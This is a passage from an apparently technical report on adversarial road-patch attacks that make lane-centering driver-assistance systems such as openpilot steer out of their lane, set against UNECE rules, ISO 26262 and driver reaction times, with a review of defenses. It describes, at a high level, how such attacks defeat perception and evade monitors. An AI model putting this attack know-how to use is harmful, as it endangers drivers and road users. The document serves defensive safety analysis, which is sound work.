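comma's target for openpilot is less than a third of that. A driver with both hands on the wheel can pull with 50 newtons, but one with two fingers on the rim might need a moment to get a better grip.

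UNECE rules require braking to override the speed control, but they don't require it to stop the automated steering. A driver who brakes when the car drifts may therefore slow down while the car keeps following the false lane. openpilot's own rule is stricter because pressing the brake pedal switches off both.

The rules for resuming speed control and steering differ in the same way. After the driver brakes, speed control must stay off until the driver takes a separate action to restart it. Steering has no such rule. A system may stay active while the driver steers, as long as the driver's input has priority, and may then resume centering the car. This suits a driver steering around a pothole, the regulation's own example. On an attacked stretch of road, it also permits Volkswagen-style reactivation, which could automatically steer the car back into a false lane.

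### Warnings for hands and eyes

Before Regulation 171, lane centering in Europe came under UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment, which required the car to check only for hands on the wheel. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, describes warnings that escalated so slowly that a driver could let go for a minute before the system switched itself off. At 120 km/h (75 mph), the car would travel two kilometers in that time.

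Regulation 171 shortened these times and added monitoring of the driver's gaze. The table shows the latest moment for each step, counted from when the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away. The times for the later steps are sums of the intervals in the original version.

| Step | Regulation 79, hands | Regulation 171, hands | Regulation 171, eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 15 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the eyes are on the road | 5 s |
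| Stronger warning | 30 s | 15 to 20 s | 8 s |
| Order to take over at once | None | None | 13 s |
| Last resort | 60 s, system switches off | 25 to 30 s, car begins a safe stop | 18 s, car begins a safe stop |

The more important change is that the car must now bring itself to a stop as a last resort. Under the old rules, if the driver fell unconscious, the car would eventually have nobody steering it. A system that can suggest and make lane changes must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a highway if that is safe. If the last resort is triggered more than once in a drive, the driver must not be able to switch the system on again until the car is next started.

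Even this stop could go wrong during a long attack, because a car that misreads its lane may follow the false lane while it brakes.

Some of the UNECE wording addresses what went wrong in San Antonio, where BlueCruise restarted its timer whenever the driver looked at the road for 0.2 seconds. UNECE also sets 0.2 seconds as the minimum for a driver to count as attentive again, but requires a "sufficient duration depending on the situation". Carmakers must have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods. That requirement is close to what the NTSB asked of Ford and just as vague.

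Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away, even when the screen there shows something related to driving. Mütze says ETSC proposed this because drivers could otherwise have used apps on the central screen without a warning. A phone held between the driver's eyes and the road, as in Philadelphia, could still fool a system that measures only gaze direction. UNECE acknowledges in its introduction to the regulation that current monitoring cannot directly detect whether the driver's mind is on the road.

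Mütze objects mainly to the five-second limit. He wanted it set at two seconds because a 2006 study of everyday driving found that glances longer than that at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. His case is strong for ordinary distraction, but either limit is too long to help during an attack as fast as the patch.

### Hands off, with lane changes nobody asked for

In the original version, the paragraphs on hands-free driving are empty and marked "reserved". Mütze (2024) reports in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that the EU granted Ford and BMW exemptions to sell hands-free systems in 2024, before the amendments had filled those paragraphs. The 01 series of amendments then allowed other carmakers to sell them too.

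According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the 02 series goes further by allowing cars to overtake without first getting the driver's approval. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it on all other roads, including city streets.

Lane changes that the car starts by itself could make an attack harder to recognize. In today's cars, a driver who sees the lane line approaching without having asked for a lane change knows that something is wrong. In a car that changes lanes by itself, the same movement may be intended. The original version already requires the turn signal to flash for three seconds before the car crosses the line, with limited exceptions, so a drift without a signal would still be suspicious. But a fast attack leaves the driver no time to notice that the signal is missing.

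UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) reproduces the minutes of a January 2026 meeting at which China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions of the regulation before extending them. Norway's representative raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series adds uses and is not meant to repair safety problems in the previous one. The chair of the wider working party said the group would welcome safety data from any delegation. Norway liked the stricter driver monitoring but worried that the new freedoms bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving.

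The question was fair, and the reply did not answer it. The Phoenix test suggests that attentive hands-free drivers can correct an abrupt drift within a second and a half, but it tested only 18 people, and the shoulder was empty.

ETSC raises a more basic objection, that better automation makes drivers less attentive and so a worse safeguard just as the car takes on more of the driving. Mütze cites a study suggesting that Tesla drivers stay alert because Autopilot makes mistakes often enough to keep them busy, but he notes that no regulator could require a car to fail regularly for that purpose. He would prefer carmakers to develop Level 3 systems, which take over responsibility as well as the steering.

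### "Controllable", with no reaction time

The main requirement for the car's own errors is that everything the system does must remain controllable, including when it fails or switches off. UNECE defines controllability as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazardous condition occurs. Carmakers must take into account "the driver's potential reaction time, as relevant to the situation", and can do so through measures such as limiting the steering, adjusting the car's position in the lane or monitoring the driver.

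The regulation doesn't specify that reaction time or how far the car may move before the driver corrects it. The carmaker describes its design, and the authority judges it from documents and from tests on a track and on public roads. One authority could accept a design that assumes the driver reacts in one second, while another could insist on two and a half.

When a car is keeping its lane, the new regulation normally allows the carmaker to specify a sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s². The sideways jerk, averaged over any half second, may be at most 5 m/s³. Regulation 79 has the same acceleration limit for passenger cars and practically the same jerk limit, so the new regulation changed driver monitoring much more than steering.

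How quickly could a car within these limits leave its lane? If the acceleration builds up steadily at 5 m/s³, it takes 0.6 seconds to reach 3 m/s². In that time, a centered RAV4 moves

5 × 0.6³ / 6 = 0.18 meters

and reaches a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s. It then covers the remaining 0.555 meters to the highway line in another 0.38 seconds, for a total of 0.98 seconds.

Because the jerk limit is averaged over half a second, the car could leave its lane sooner. If lateral acceleration jumped by 2.5 m/s² at the start, jerk would still average 5 m/s³ over that half second, and the car would reach the line after about 0.76 seconds. Real steering can't change acceleration instantly, so the true minimum lies between the two figures. On a local road with 2.7-meter lanes, the same calculations give 0.48 to 0.70 seconds. The dirty road patch attack took 0.9 seconds on average to move the car out of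 its lane, so a car could stay within both limits and leave its lane about as fast.

The regulation requires that an active system not cross a lane marking unintentionally, so crossing the line would still be a failure. But this requirement applies only within the system's boundaries, the conditions the carmaker designed it for. The carmaker must list the boundaries that the system cannot detect and justify to the authority why this does not make it unsafe. That provision could, in principle, force a carmaker to explain what happens when road markings are misleading. It does not mention deliberate deception, though, and a carmaker could argue that an attack is outside any boundary it ought to have declared.

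The required backups have the weakness the Camry test exposed. Every car with such a system must have automatic emergency braking and either a lane-departure warning or a function that prevents lane departures. The steering system must not suppress the emergency braking, but it may suppress emergency functions that control the car's sideways movement if the rules for those functions allow it. A lane-departure warning that uses the same false lane would not go off even if it were on.

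UNECE also requires the system to detect failures, such as a blocked or misaligned sensor. In a patch attack, the camera is neither blocked nor misaligned.

### Ten seconds for a Level 3 driver

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function sold by Mercedes-Benz and others. Because the driver may stop supervising, the regulation allows a transition period before they must be back in control. IOTA's *DfT concern over 10 second rule for all lane keeping systems* gives this period as ten seconds from the alert. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows down, switches on its hazard lights and eventually stops.

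The UK's Department for Transport (DfT) doubts that the ten-second limit is always long enough, because results in the research it reviewed varied so much. People using a phone took back control sooner than others, but some may not have understood what they had to do next. Liang and colleagues cite an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in some studies were almost 20 seconds.

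Regulation 171 does not give the driver a transition period before taking over. Its strongest alert means the driver must take over immediately, because at Level 2 the driver is supposed to be supervising already.

A ten-second transition would not protect a Level 3 car from a dirty road patch either, because the ten seconds start only when the car issues a takeover request. If the car treats the false lane as real, it issues no request, and the driver may legitimately be watching a film. Level 3, which Mütze prefers, would settle who is responsible for such a crash, but to prevent one, the car would have to detect the attack without the driver's help.

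### How ISO 26262 credits the driver

ISO 26262, the standard for hazards from malfunctioning vehicle electronics, gives controllability a number. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate it in three ways:

- Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt.
- Exposure (E0 to E4) is how common the driving situation is.
- Controllability (C0 to C3) is how likely drivers and others are to avoid the harm.

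Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous design and testing. QM, for "quality management", means ordinary good practice is enough. The table shows the result for the most severe hazards, which could kill.

| Share of driving time in this situation | C1: at least 99% avoid harm | C2: at least 90% | C3: fewer than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
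| E4: more than 10% | B | C | D |
| E3: 1% to 10% | A | B | C |
| E2: less than 1% | QM | A | B |

NHTSA applied this method to hazards such as the car leaving its lane in its assessment of a generic lane-centering system. Suppose a malfunction steers the car out of its lane on a highway. Highway driving is common and the crash could be fatal, so the function has to meet level D if fewer than 90% of drivers can correct the error. If at least 99% can, level B is enough. These ratings are illustrative, not NHTSA's, but in general each step up in the share of drivers who can correct an error lowers the required level by one.

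That confidence often rests on small tests. The standard treats 20 drivers who all succeed as reasonable evidence for C2. If only 85% of all drivers could handle the error, the chance that 20 out of 20 would succeed is

0.85^20 = 3.9%

A perfect result therefore makes a success rate below 85% unlikely, though it doesn't prove a rate of 90%. To show 99% with similar confidence, about 300 drivers would all have to succeed. The 18 drivers in Phoenix come close to the smaller test if success means avoiding a crash, but several of them failed if it means staying in the lane. All of them were paying attention, whereas a real malfunction would also affect drivers who were looking at a phone.

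### A fault doesn't choose its moment

The exposure rating assumes that a failure is no more likely in one place than in another, which is reasonable for faults such as a loose connection or a software error. If a car spends less than 1% of its time beside concrete barriers, fewer than one in 100 of these faults should occur there, so the standard gives that situation a lower exposure rating.

An attacker can cancel that credit by putting the patch beside a barrier. Suppose engineers rate a steering error in a narrow lane next to a barrier as E2, because cars are rarely there, and as C2, because they assume a gradual drift that most drivers could correct. The table gives level A. With the patch there, every passing car is next to the barrier when the error occurs, which corresponds to E4. If the attack is also too fast for most drivers to correct, controllability falls to C3. The same hazard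 is then level D, three levels higher.

The attack by Zhou and colleagues went further by starting only when the car was already close to a lane line. An attacker with only a patch can't time the attack that precisely or see whether the driver is looking at a phone. But a patch stays on the road, where many drivers will encounter it, some of them distracted. Faults in different cars are usually independent, unless the same software error causes them.

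ISO 26262 was not meant to cover patch attacks. During one, the camera, the network and the motor all work as designed, so nothing malfunctions in the standard's sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that perform badly without a fault, but it leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards.

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, would be the natural place for rules on deliberate attacks. It requires carmakers to run a system for managing cyber risks and to assess those risks for each type of vehicle. Its list of threats mostly covers servers, wireless connections, software updates and code inside the car, and does not include misleading road markings. The closest entry is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held against a sensor in the gearbox.

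Regulation 155 requires carmakers to consider relevant risks beyond those it lists, so an authority could demand an analysis of road patches. The authority could also accept that paint on a public road is not a cyber threat, because it involves no access to the vehicle's electronics. Regulation 171 doesn't resolve this question, because its tampering clause covers unauthorized changes to the system's own software and hardware. Even if Regulation 155 does cover road patches, it would require a risk assessment and suitable protection but set no minimum time for the driver to react.

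### Europe, the United States and China in late 2026

EU rules that took effect in July 2026 require new cars to have a camera watching the driver's face, according to *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026). The rules apply whether or not the car has lane centering. Mütze described the underlying requirements in 2024. Above 50 km/h (31 mph), the car must warn a distracted driver within 3.5 seconds, or within 5 in exceptional situations. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. The highway limit is stricter than the one for Level 2 systems. But the minimum requirement covers only long looks toward the lap or feet, so the car would not have to warn a driver reading a phone mounted on the dashboard.

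Europe also has trouble learning from crashes. Regulation 171 requires carmakers to tell the approval authority about serious crashes in which the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. But they only have to report crashes they become aware of, and Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum. Carmakers must also report each year how often the system switched itself off because of a detected fault, but not how often drivers corrected the steering, which is where a silent failure or an unsuccessful attack would show up. ETSC says Europe is "driving blind" without a central agency to investigate these crashes, unlike the United States, where carmakers must report them to NHTSA.

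No US federal safety standard sets requirements for Level 2 lane centering or its driver monitoring, although the NTSB has asked NHTSA to create one. National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) describes a study of more advanced driver monitoring that NHTSA proposed in June 2026. Besides gaze and head position, the prototype would use the driver's heart rate, how the driver handles the car and whether the driver looks at hazards. The 48 participants would each make four ten-minute drives in a simulator while reading numbers aloud from a tablet. Only the last drive would require them to avoid a collision, for example by braking.

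A system that checks whether the driver has seen a particular hazard could help with drivers who face the road without taking it in. It would first have to recognize the hazard itself, though, which it can't do in a silent failure. The study is also small. If half the participants used each kind of monitoring, a 50% crash rate in one group would have a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 24) = 20 percentage points

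either way. Its origin is a 2021 law on drunk and impaired driving, so it may never lead to rules on lane centering. Public comments closed on August 10, 2026.

In China, a crash prompted the government to act. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was driving on an expressway in Anhui province at 116 km/h (72 mph) with its driver assistance on. Roadworks had closed its lane. The car hit a concrete barrier, and three people died. Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data:

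| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Alert for hands off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead, and the car begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steering left and braking |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier, with a last confirmed speed of 97 km/h (60 mph) |

The driver responded within about a second, faster than the average in most takeover studies, but had only one to three seconds left. Even braking hard at 8 m/s², a car needs about four seconds to stop from 116 km/h. The case involved no attack or steering failure, but it shows that a driver can take over promptly and still be too late if the warning comes late. The ten seconds in Regulation 157 would have changed the outcome only if the car had detected the roadworks much earlier.

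The following month, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems can do. In September 2025, it published a draft mandatory safety standard for combined driver assistance, its term for Level 2. At the UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions of Regulation 171 were safe enough. He said China was watching the regulation closely while it developed its own standard.

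## Detecting the attack: what the car should do next

In the Xiaomi crash, the driver took over within about a second of the warning and still hit the barrier. A car that could detect an attack on its lane detection would have the same problem if all it did was warn the driver. Suppose an attack would take the car to the highway line in 0.9 seconds, about the average for the dirty road patch, and the car detects it after 0.2 seconds. A warning at that moment leaves the driver

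0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 seconds

before the car reaches the line. The driver has even less time to act, because a correction as hard as the attack has to begin within 0.64 seconds of the start, or 0.44 seconds after the warning. Attentive people on the test track took 0.76 to 0.82 seconds to respond to an alarm that they may have been expecting.

The warning is much more useful if the car also stops following the false lane. After 0.2 seconds, the car has moved less than 4 centimeters sideways and is drifting at about 0.36 m/s. If it straightens its wheels then, it takes another 1.9 seconds to reach the line, and the driver has about 1.8 seconds to start steering instead of 0.44. Every participant in Phoenix started steering in less than 1.8 seconds.

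After detecting an attack, the car should keep steering along a path it has good reason to trust, warn the driver and let the driver override it at any time. On a straight road, switching lane centering off might work about as well, because a car's wheels tend to straighten by themselves. In a highway bend, however, a car that stops steering can leave its lane in under a second, so handing back the steering at once could itself cause a lane departure.

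Braking also helps, but it doesn't slow the car quickly enough to replace steering. Braking at 4 m/s² for 0.7 seconds reduces the car's speed by only 2.8 m/s, about a tenth of its speed at 65 mph. The harder problem is finding a reliable path when the camera is the main source of information about the lane.

### Filtering the camera image

If software could remove the attack from the image, the car would not need a new path or a handoff. Sato and colleagues tried five filters that process each image before it reaches the lane-detection network. JPEG compression discards fine detail, bit-depth reduction limits the number of brightness levels, and median blurring replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. A fourth filter adds random noise to disrupt the attacker's pattern. The fifth is an autoencoder, a neural network that reconstructs the image to look more like the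 ordinary images it was trained on.

At filter settings that kept the car in its lane in every attack-free scenario, the patch still succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenarios. Stronger filtering stopped more attacks, but it also made the car leave its lane on roads without a patch. Sato and colleagues suggest that these filters mainly disrupt changes too faint for people to see, whereas the patch is a visible pattern on the road. A filter strong enough to erase the patch may well erase lane paint too.

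*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* tested four of the same filters against its strips of sunlight and also found that they gave only limited protection.

### Steering by the detector's uncertainty

In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), Jiao, Liang and colleagues changed how openpilot plans and steers when lane detection becomes unreliable, without altering the image. Three of them had also worked on the patch attack.

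openpilot's network outputs the two lane lines, a confidence score for each, and a predicted path. The planner then averages the lines and the path, giving a line more weight when its score is high. As the car approached the patch, the scores dropped sharply. openpilot responded by relying more on the predicted path, but the patch bent that as well.

Jiao and colleagues use the drop in confidence as an alarm. Once the score falls below a threshold, their software estimates how wrong each detected point on the lane lines could be. Part of this estimate is data uncertainty, which comes from noise in the image and which the network calculates directly. The rest is model uncertainty, which is high when the scene differs from those in the training data. To measure it, the software runs the network 20 times, randomly leaving out a fifth of the units in some layers each time, and calculates how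 much the results vary. The two add up as variances:

σ²(total) = σ²(data) + σ²(model)

The software then moves each lane line toward the middle of the lane by σ(total). Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two lines usually meet ahead. The software treats the triangle they form in front of the car as the safe area.

A new path runs between these adjusted lines, closer to the more certain one. If the uncertainties along the left line add up to three times those along the right, the left line gets a weight of 0.25 and the right line 0.75. The software blends this path with openpilot's original one according to the confidence score c:

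desired path = (1 − c) × new path + c × original path

At a confidence of 0.2, the new path therefore counts for 80%.

The software also keeps the network's last seven outputs, covering 0.35 seconds, and plans with the one that has the highest confidence. This works because openpilot plans about 100 meters ahead, and a car at 20 m/s (45 mph) moves only 7 meters in 0.35 seconds. But one of the attack patches was 96 meters long, and a car at that speed takes 4.8 seconds to cross it. If confidence stays low for more than 0.35 seconds, every stored output was produced during the attack.

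When choosing the steering angle, the controller adds a penalty that rises steeply as the car approaches either adjusted line. The car also brakes hard if it is going too fast for the uncertain conditions.

The reported improvement of 55% to 90% is the reduction in the car's greatest lateral deviation in a driving simulator, where Jiao and colleagues varied the patch's position and how much of its surface carried the attack pattern. The original openpilot moved 0.8 to 1.2 meters off course, and the modified version moved 0.1 to 0.4 meters. In a separate test with recorded images of a straight highway, the deviation fell by about 67%, from more than 1.5 meters.

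On a highway, this could mean the driver's reaction time hardly matters, because a 0.4-meter deviation leaves a centered RAV4 more than 0.3 meters from the line. On a local road with a 0.285-meter margin, the same deviation would take the car over the line. Neither test included a driver, so the percentage doesn't measure how many crashes the system prevents or how well drivers respond.

More seriously, Jiao and colleagues designed their patches with the original method. An attacker who knew about the defense could try to design a patch that bends the detected lane while keeping confidence high. If that worked, none of the later steps would begin. Jiao and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate. They report that confidence stayed fairly stable without an attack, but a few simulated and recorded drives cannot show how often a car would brake hard because of worn lane paint.

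### Comparing the lane with other evidence

A check separate from the lane detector does not depend on the detector's confidence. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021) adds a step that checks the detected lanes and can work with any lane detector. It caught over 95% of the attacks in its tests, with little effect on accuracy or speed, and also performed well against attacks designed to evade it. The check aims to reveal that a detected lane is false, not to find the real one, so the car would still need something else to steer by.

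The car can briefly use its recent path to judge where the lane should be, because real lanes rarely jump sideways. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* tested a Kalman filter, which predicts the lane's position from earlier frames and combines the prediction with the new detection. The filter prevented 58.5% to 68.0% of the cases in which the software would have accepted the false lane. This was much better than filtering the image, but at least 32% of those cases still got through. A false lane that bends gradually could be harder to reject than strips that appear suddenly, because it changes only slightly from frame to frame. A real change, such as temporary lines at roadworks, could also look like an attack.

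Independent sensors avoid this problem if the attack doesn't affect them too. Sato and colleagues consider lidar, which measures distances with laser light and can also detect lane paint by how strongly it reflects. At the time, a suitable unit cost at least $4,000, and Level 2 cars generally didn't have one. The researchers think a detailed map of the lane lines is more practical, although carmakers would have to keep it accurate for every road. Tesla has rejected such maps for Autopilot as a "non-scalable approach".

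A map check compares the lane the camera detects with the lane on the map, so it also depends on knowing exactly where the car is and which way it is pointing. An error of just 1° in the car's heading shifts the mapped lane, 50 meters ahead, by

50 m × tan(1°) = 0.87 m

That is more than the RAV4's highway margin. Checking only the lane right beside the car would reduce this error, but the false bend may not appear there until the car has begun to follow it. Checking early is therefore more likely to raise false alarms, but waiting leaves the driver less time.

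### The cost of a false alarm

Openpilot processes 20 camera frames per second, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of frames would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. To limit false alarms to one in 100 hours of driving, it could wrongly flag only one frame in 7.2 million.

Waiting for four suspicious frames in a row would remove most isolated errors, but it would take about 0.2 seconds, the entire detection time in the example above. It would also do little to prevent false alarms from a shadow or reflection that stays in view for several seconds. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* tested lane detectors on simulated images with 14 kinds of natural but misleading conditions. On average, accuracy fell by 5.27% and the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and invented lines, fell by 10.49%. Shadows reduced accuracy the most.

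If a shadow sets off the alarm and the car is about to follow the shadow's edge, the driver needs the warning as much as in an attack. Alarms are needless when the software would have steered correctly anyway, and there may be many of these on worn roads. Yang and colleagues estimate that low confidence reported by their second camera system identified 80% of the seconds in which lane lines were hard to perceive, far more than the car's own display did. Low confidence is therefore a useful sign of poor visibility, but poor visibility doesn't always lead to a steering error.

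Yang and colleagues warn that drivers may start to ignore repeated needless alerts or switch the function off, but still consider failing to alert the driver more dangerous. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) cites earlier evidence that false alarms and missed warnings both reduce trust. To produce different levels of trust, the study made four of eight takeover requests false for one group and omitted four for another.

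A test-track study of 36 people supports the view that failing to warn the driver is worse than a false alarm. In TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), participants rode several uneventful laps in an automated car, then experienced a false takeover request and three dangerous situations without a warning, including a slow drift into the opposite lane and a sudden swerve to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there. People took over successfully after the false alarm, and the researchers found their response "of little concern". Without a warning, participants who were monitoring the car failed to take over successfully in 24% to 61% of cases, depending on the situation, and those busy with a tablet failed in 58% to 89%.

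This is good evidence that one needless request does little immediate harm, but it can't show how people respond to the twentieth. The harm also depends on what else the car does when it warns the driver. If it stops steering in a bend, a false alarm can cause the lane departure it was meant to prevent. If it brakes hard, the car behind may hit it. More false alarms are acceptable if the car sounds a tone, keeps steering and slows down gently.

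### When there is no driver to ask

Level 4 driverless cars don't rely on a person to take over, so they need a response to attacks that works without a handoff. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023), by Shen, Luo and colleagues, presents one. These cars locate themselves on a detailed map by combining GPS, lidar and motion sensors. False GPS signals can corrupt the estimated position and make the car steer out of its lane.

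The defense uses lane detection to check the car's position. It compares the car's distance from the lane center according to the map with the distance according to the camera, and adds up the differences over time. The software tested by Chen and colleagues did much the same with steering and speed commands. When the total passes a threshold, the car stops in its lane, braking at 4 m/s². Shen and colleagues rejected pulling over because a car that doesn't know its position can't safely find the roadside.

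From 26.3 m/s (59 mph), the average speed in one set of highway recordings, stopping takes 6.6 seconds and 86 meters. The car has to steer all that time with at least one unreliable source of position. The software therefore combines both sources but gives less weight to the one that has recently reported the larger deviations, because following it would make the car steer further from its course. Each source gets an uncertainty score:

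uncertainty = λ × √(its recent deviations / the other source's recent deviations) + (1 − λ) × its own reported uncertainty

The setting λ determines how much the comparison counts. If the map-based position has recently deviated four times as much as the camera-based one, the square root of the ratio is 2 for the map and 0.5 for the camera. The camera then has more influence, even if the map-based system reports high certainty.

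In 562 simulated attacks based on real driving data, the defense detected every attack and raised no false alarms. The car touched a lane line in only four cases, and it always stopped inside its lane. With braking alone, more than 75% of attacks in the highway recordings, where the average speed was 26.3 m/s, still took the car off the road, even though the software had detected them correctly. This supports the worked example's conclusion that detecting an attack and slowing down are not enough without a trustworthy path.

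Shen and colleagues also tested a small research vehicle in a parking lot at up to 9 mph. The vehicle stopped within 10 centimeters of the lane center with the defense, but without the defense they had to stop it by remote control to keep it from hitting the curb.

The defense relies on lane detection, which the dirty road patch attacks. In principle, comparing two sources can reveal an attack on either one, and Shen and colleagues report that the car could still stop safely when an attacker targeted lane detection during the response. But a Level 2 car usually has no second source precise enough to compare with lane detection. Simultaneous attacks on both sources could also defeat the defense, though they would be difficult to coordinate. An extended version of *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* suggests using stop lines and crosswalks where there are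 no lane lines.

The patch also leaves less time to react than a GPS attack does. In the defense's tests, the car had typically moved a little under half a meter before detection. The fastest GPS attack in the simulator took ten seconds to move the car 2 meters. The patch would move it half a meter in about 0.74 seconds, leaving only 0.16 seconds before the car reached the highway line.

Stopping in a live lane is a last resort, even when the car stops as intended. Shen and colleagues argue that it should not cause a collision if the driver behind keeps a safe distance and speed. But in both BlueCruise crashes, a car using driver assistance hit a vehicle that had stopped in its lane. If the driver is responsive, it is better for a Level 2 car to hold its course and slow down only until the driver is steering.

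### Fallback designs from 2025 and 2026

Newer designs often hand control to other software instead of the driver. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a verified backup module takes control as soon as a detector flags the main one as faulty or compromised. This avoids waiting for a human to react, but the backup also needs a reliable view of the road. *Driving Through Uncertainty* (2025) warns that fallback systems that depend on perception remain vulnerable to sensor failures and attacks, and that emergency stops disrupt traffic.

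*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes two monitors: one compares the outputs of different models to catch perception errors, and the other looks for scenes unlike the training data. In an initial evaluation, the first found disagreements and the second recognized unfamiliar scenes, but the researchers tested them separately and did not measure error rates. They had not yet tested the automatic switch to a fallback path, so the evaluation can't show whether the car would change course in time.

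Some safeguards don't need to identify an attack. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) proposes slowing the car when its perception becomes unstable, limiting abrupt changes in braking, and requiring an obstacle to persist briefly before emergency braking begins. Slowing down when lane detection becomes unstable would cause little disruption if the alarm were false, but a patch that produces a steady false lane might not trigger the slowdown.

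*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) presents a method that corrects the car's perceived state while it drives. In one example, the steering stayed close to what perfect perception would have produced, except where the road began to curve slightly more. There, high uncertainty caused a large steering command. A driver who felt the wheel turn sharply might override a correction meant to protect the car.

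Researchers have not settled how a lane-centering system under attack should share control with the driver. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes designs that request a takeover only when the automation can no longer cope and the driver can safely take over. It also describes a design that gives a panicking driver less control over the steering to prevent destabilizing movements, but a driver may need to steer sharply to correct for an attack. The review finds that most methods assume idealized fault detection, a poor assumption when an attacker is trying to avoid detection. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), an attack moved a vehicle 1.25 meters off course while none of the tested monitors raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of samples.
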